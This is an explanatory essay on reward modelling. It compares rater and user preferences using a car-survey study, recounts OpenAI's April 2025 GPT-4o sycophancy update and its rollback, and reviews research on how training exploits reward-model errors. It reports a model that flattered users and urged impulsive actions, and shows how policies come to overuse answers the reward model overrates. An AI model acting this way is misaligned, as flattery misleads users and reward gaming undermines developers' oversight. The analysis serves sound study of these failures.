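Brownstone and colleagues attribute the lower joint forecasts to the body-type constants. In the plain logit, scale also affects the forecasts. If a vehicle's disadvantages give it odds of 1 to 3 against a rival at the survey's scale, its odds at the scale of real purchases are about 1 to 11. Noisy survey answers can therefore make an unpopular product look more popular than it is, even if respondents make the right trade-offs.

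Switching from plain to mixed logit changed the forecasts about as much as adding the purchase data did. Mixed logit predicts more buyers for electric cars because it allows some households to like them much more than the average household does. It also raises the estimate of s from 0.45 to 1.63. Much of what looked like noise in the survey came from differences in taste, mainly for fuels. Once the model allowed for these differences, the survey choices had less noise than the purchases.

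Nobody could check these forecasts directly against sales, because the scenario left out used cars and the cost of replacing batteries. The joint forecasts for sports cars and sport utility vehicles are more realistic, but partly because the researchers took the body-type constants from real purchases. The study is a better guide to combining the two kinds of data than to how accurate the result is.

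A developer could use the same method to combine raters' comparisons with records of what people did with answers. The comparisons could vary qualities that rarely vary separately in ordinary use, while the records would set the scale and correct constants such as a general liking for a particular format. The two datasets would need some features in common. With thousands of unlabelled features, the developer couldn't decide one by one which weights to share, but could test whether raters and users trade off a few measurable qualities, such as length and factual accuracy, in the same way. If they don't, a single scale factor would not reconcile the two datasets.

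### A rater's position

Raters resemble survey respondents. They usually have no use for the answer they choose, so a rater who picks bad travel advice won't miss a train because of it. They often judge replies to a request that someone else invented. They may also be in a hurry, like the contractors who judged Christiano and colleagues' clips within seconds.

Raters may also choose what they think people ought to prefer. Brownstone and colleagues worried that respondents would choose an electric car to show support for clean air, even if they were unwilling to pay for one. A rater might likewise choose an answer with a long safety warning because it seems responsible, but skip such warnings when reading answers to their own questions.

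However, a rater sees the actual answer, whereas the car survey's respondents had to imagine a vehicle from a list of features. Seeing the answer should help raters judge qualities that are apparent on the page, such as clarity or humour. But seeing the real product doesn't necessarily remove hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt expected the bias to be smaller when people could inspect or test a product first, but found no significant difference.

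How much a rater learns from seeing an answer depends on what the answer is for. Someone who reads a poem gets most of what it offers by reading it, so a rater's reaction may be close to a user's. The value of a computer program depends on whether it works, and a rater who only reads the code is much like a survey respondent reading about a car. The model's developer can give raters the time and tools to run the program before they choose.

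## Training on users' approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Raters have no use for the answers they judge, so they may choose differently from users. A developer could avoid this problem by training on the reactions of users, who write their own requests and live with the results. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT whose training reward included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering.

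OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

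OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that the model complimented users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

### One reward signal among several

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model uses memory and more recent data.

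OpenAI established that it had added this signal and that the finished model was more sycophantic, but its explanation of how the two are connected is tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

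*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, was less cautious and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have tested that explanation.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone could do harm together. For example, suppose a candid answer earns 0.5 more total reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's reward by 0.2. Suppose also that the two answers start out equally likely and that the drift penalty has a weight of 0.1.

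| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | 0.7% |
| One | +0.3 | 5% |
| Two | +0.1 | 27% |
| All three | −0.1 | 73% |

A team that tested the changes one at a time would never see more than 5% flattering answers, and might reasonably approve all three.

### The tests before release

The update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. This was an external test of the kind conjoint researchers recommend, since real users were reacting to answers to their own requests.

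Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

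Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to let some users try models early, and to give more weight to hands-on testing and to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of withdrawing the update, so the accounts can't show whether they worked.

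### What people choose and what is good for them

The A/B test may have measured users' approval correctly. Economists distinguish between what people choose and what makes them better off, which we can judge partly by what they think of the choice later. Someone might order dessert at every meal and regret it every time. A restaurant can forecast its dessert sales from past orders alone, but a friend ordering for that person would also need to know about the regret.

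This problem differs from hypothetical bias, which researchers can correct with data on real choices. Here the real choices are the source of the error. We can write a user's immediate preference as

approval utility = lasting benefit + momentary appeal

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a business plan that will lose money. A candid answer has a benefit of 1 and an appeal of 0, while a flattering answer has a benefit of 0 and an appeal of 1.5. The flattering answer leads by 0.5 in approval, so 62% of users would prefer it when they first read the two answers. If later judgements depend only on benefit and are equally noisy, 73% would prefer the candid answer after trying the plan.

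A reward model fitted to the first set of choices would correctly learn a lead of 0.5 for flattery. More choices would make that estimate more precise but could not separate benefit from appeal. Combining raters' comparisons with users' choices would not help either if the developer treated the choices as the standard to match.

Users also usually give a thumbs rating after seeing only one answer, which can hide what it leaves out.

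The developer could ask users for their opinion again weeks later. But by then they may have had dozens of other conversations, and whether the business succeeded would depend partly on luck. Recording whether people keep using the product is easier, but continuing to use it is another choice, like ordering dessert again.

### Finding the attentive users

ChatGPT occasionally asks users to choose the better of two answers to a request, which avoids the problem of their seeing only one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users understand their own requests better than hired raters do, but have little reason to choose carefully. A developer can't easily use test questions to check how carefully they choose, because users decide what to ask.

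Cai and Li's solution is to take the two answers from different models, one of which is usually better. Careful users should prefer the better model more often than people who click at random. They write the probability that a user picks model A as

P(A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of comparisons model A would win if everyone chose carefully, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick model A about 37 times in 50, and an inattentive one about 25 times.

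The method starts with a guess at how attentiveness is distributed across users, estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, updates the distribution, and repeats until the estimates settle. Choices alone can't determine both η and μ. A user who picks model A 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ separately, by having experts label a few dozen comparisons.

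The method was tested on 400 simulated users who each made 50 comparisons. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both answers came from the same model, filtering did not raise the win rate, because attentive and inattentive users pick each side equally often.

The filter removes random clicking, but it can make a shared bias worse. Suppose model A flatters users and most people like flattery, so μ is 0.74. A user who sees through the flattery and picks each model half the time would get an attentiveness of zero, and the developer would discard the choices that could have corrected the reward. If experts who dislike flattery set μ below one half, the method would instead discard the choices of users who enjoy it. But the training data would then reflect the experts' judgement of what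 is good for users.

### A forecast and a search

If a company sold the candid and flattering answers as two products, the same choice model would correctly predict a 62% market share for the flattering one. But if a developer trained a language model on the same scores, with the two answers equally likely at first and a drift penalty of 0.1, the best policy would give the flattering answer 99% of the time.

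Training also favors answers that the reward model scores too highly. Manufacturers that launch the design with the best forecast also tend to pick one whose forecast is too high, but they usually compare only a few designs. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and we pick the candidate with the highest score. Separately, suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model badly overrates.

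| Candidates | Average score of the pick | Part of that score due to error | Chance that a trick is among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% |

Ordinary errors make the scores increasingly exaggerated, but the quality of the pick still improves. The trick is more dangerous because held-out comparisons would hardly reveal it. It would appear in only about 0.2% of pairs and could lower accuracy by no more than that. But if answers that use the trick score 10 and all others score 0, the best policy under a drift penalty of 1 uses it 96% of the time.

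### Accuracy before training and quality after it

This arithmetic suggests that accuracy on held-out comparisons could be a poor predictor of how a trained model will behave. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive link between the two, and several newer studies have also measured that link.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward models fitted to individual users. They used the reward model to adjust the language model's choice of each word as it wrote, rather than training a new policy for each person. They then checked how often the combined system gave a higher score to the response a user had preferred.

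*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained policies using six reward models. Each of its test pairs contains two answers of similar general quality, only one of which meets a particular user's criteria. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasoning before picking the better answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

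| Study | What the researchers compared with accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, Reddit summaries | The combined system's ranking of existing responses | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Ma and colleagues, their own test pairs | Trained policy, judged by a language model on each user's criteria | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues, two older sets of pairs | The same | 0.03 and 0.14 |
| Lai and colleagues, three benchmarks | Trained policy's average on eight tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
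| Shang and colleagues | Trained policy's gain in simulated true reward | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The studies use different correlation coefficients, so small differences between rows mean little. Rezk and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of methods. If there are no ties, their values of 0.08 and 0.31 mean that the method with the more accurate reward model also did better after guidance in 54% and 66% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Ma and colleagues present their correlation of 0.37 as evidence that their benchmark predicts performance, but with six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

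Most of the studies used language models to judge the results. None of the trained policies in the table had more than 8 billion parameters, so the correlations may be different for the largest models. Still, the studies used different data and methods, and none found accuracy to be a reliable guide.

Lai and colleagues' clearest example involves two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each to train the same language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model improved when trained with Qwen3-14B and got much worse when trained with RRM-32B.

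The researchers traced the difference to the reasons the models gave for their correct choices. In one illustration, someone says their presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic answer over a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A language model trained on that judgement could learn to write more bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

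A measure that counted a choice as correct only if the reason for it was also sound correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96. That result comes from only a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give better reasons. Another language model judged whether the reasons were sound.

Raj's correction for harsh and generous PRISM raters left accuracy unchanged. In a reinforcement learning test, however, performance collapsed under the uncorrected reward once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but not under the corrected one.

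Using the reward model to judge its own results hides such failures. In another test, Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles for research papers and compared them with the real titles. One reward model scored the titles written under its guidance above unguided ones 99.8% of the time, but the guided titles overlapped slightly less with the real ones. Two other reward models differed in accuracy by 19 percentage points, yet the titles written under their guidance matched the real ones equally well. For the larger language models, putting relevant examples of the author's earlier titles in the prompt worked better than using any of the reward models.

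### Errors that do no harm

Training does not exploit every error in a reward. Shang and colleagues explain why through the way reinforcement learning changes probabilities. In a simplified version, each step makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's current average and less likely if it scores below. The size of the change also depends on how likely the answer already is.

An error is therefore usually harmless if the answer's score is still below average, unless that answer is the best one. Errors also matter little for answers that the policy almost never gives. The highest-scoring policy could use the rare trick heavily, yet a short training run might barely increase its use. This protection weakens as training gets longer, because Shang and colleagues' proof then requires the answer to be exponentially rarer.

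Some reward errors help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer had 0.8, and all the others had −1. At the start, the policy was much more likely to give the mediocre answer. It stalled on that answer when the researchers trained it on the true rewards, but moved straight to the best answer when they wrongly scored the mediocre one at −1.

These results come from a simplified model with a single request, but they suggest a better way to count a reward model's mistakes. Shang and colleagues tried an accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scored every rejected answer below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

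Flattery is unlikely to be one of the harmless errors. A language model can easily produce flattery, so training doesn't have to discover a rare behavior, and flattery will score above average if users approve of it. Developers therefore need to test for it in the trained model, as OpenAI decided to do after the April update.
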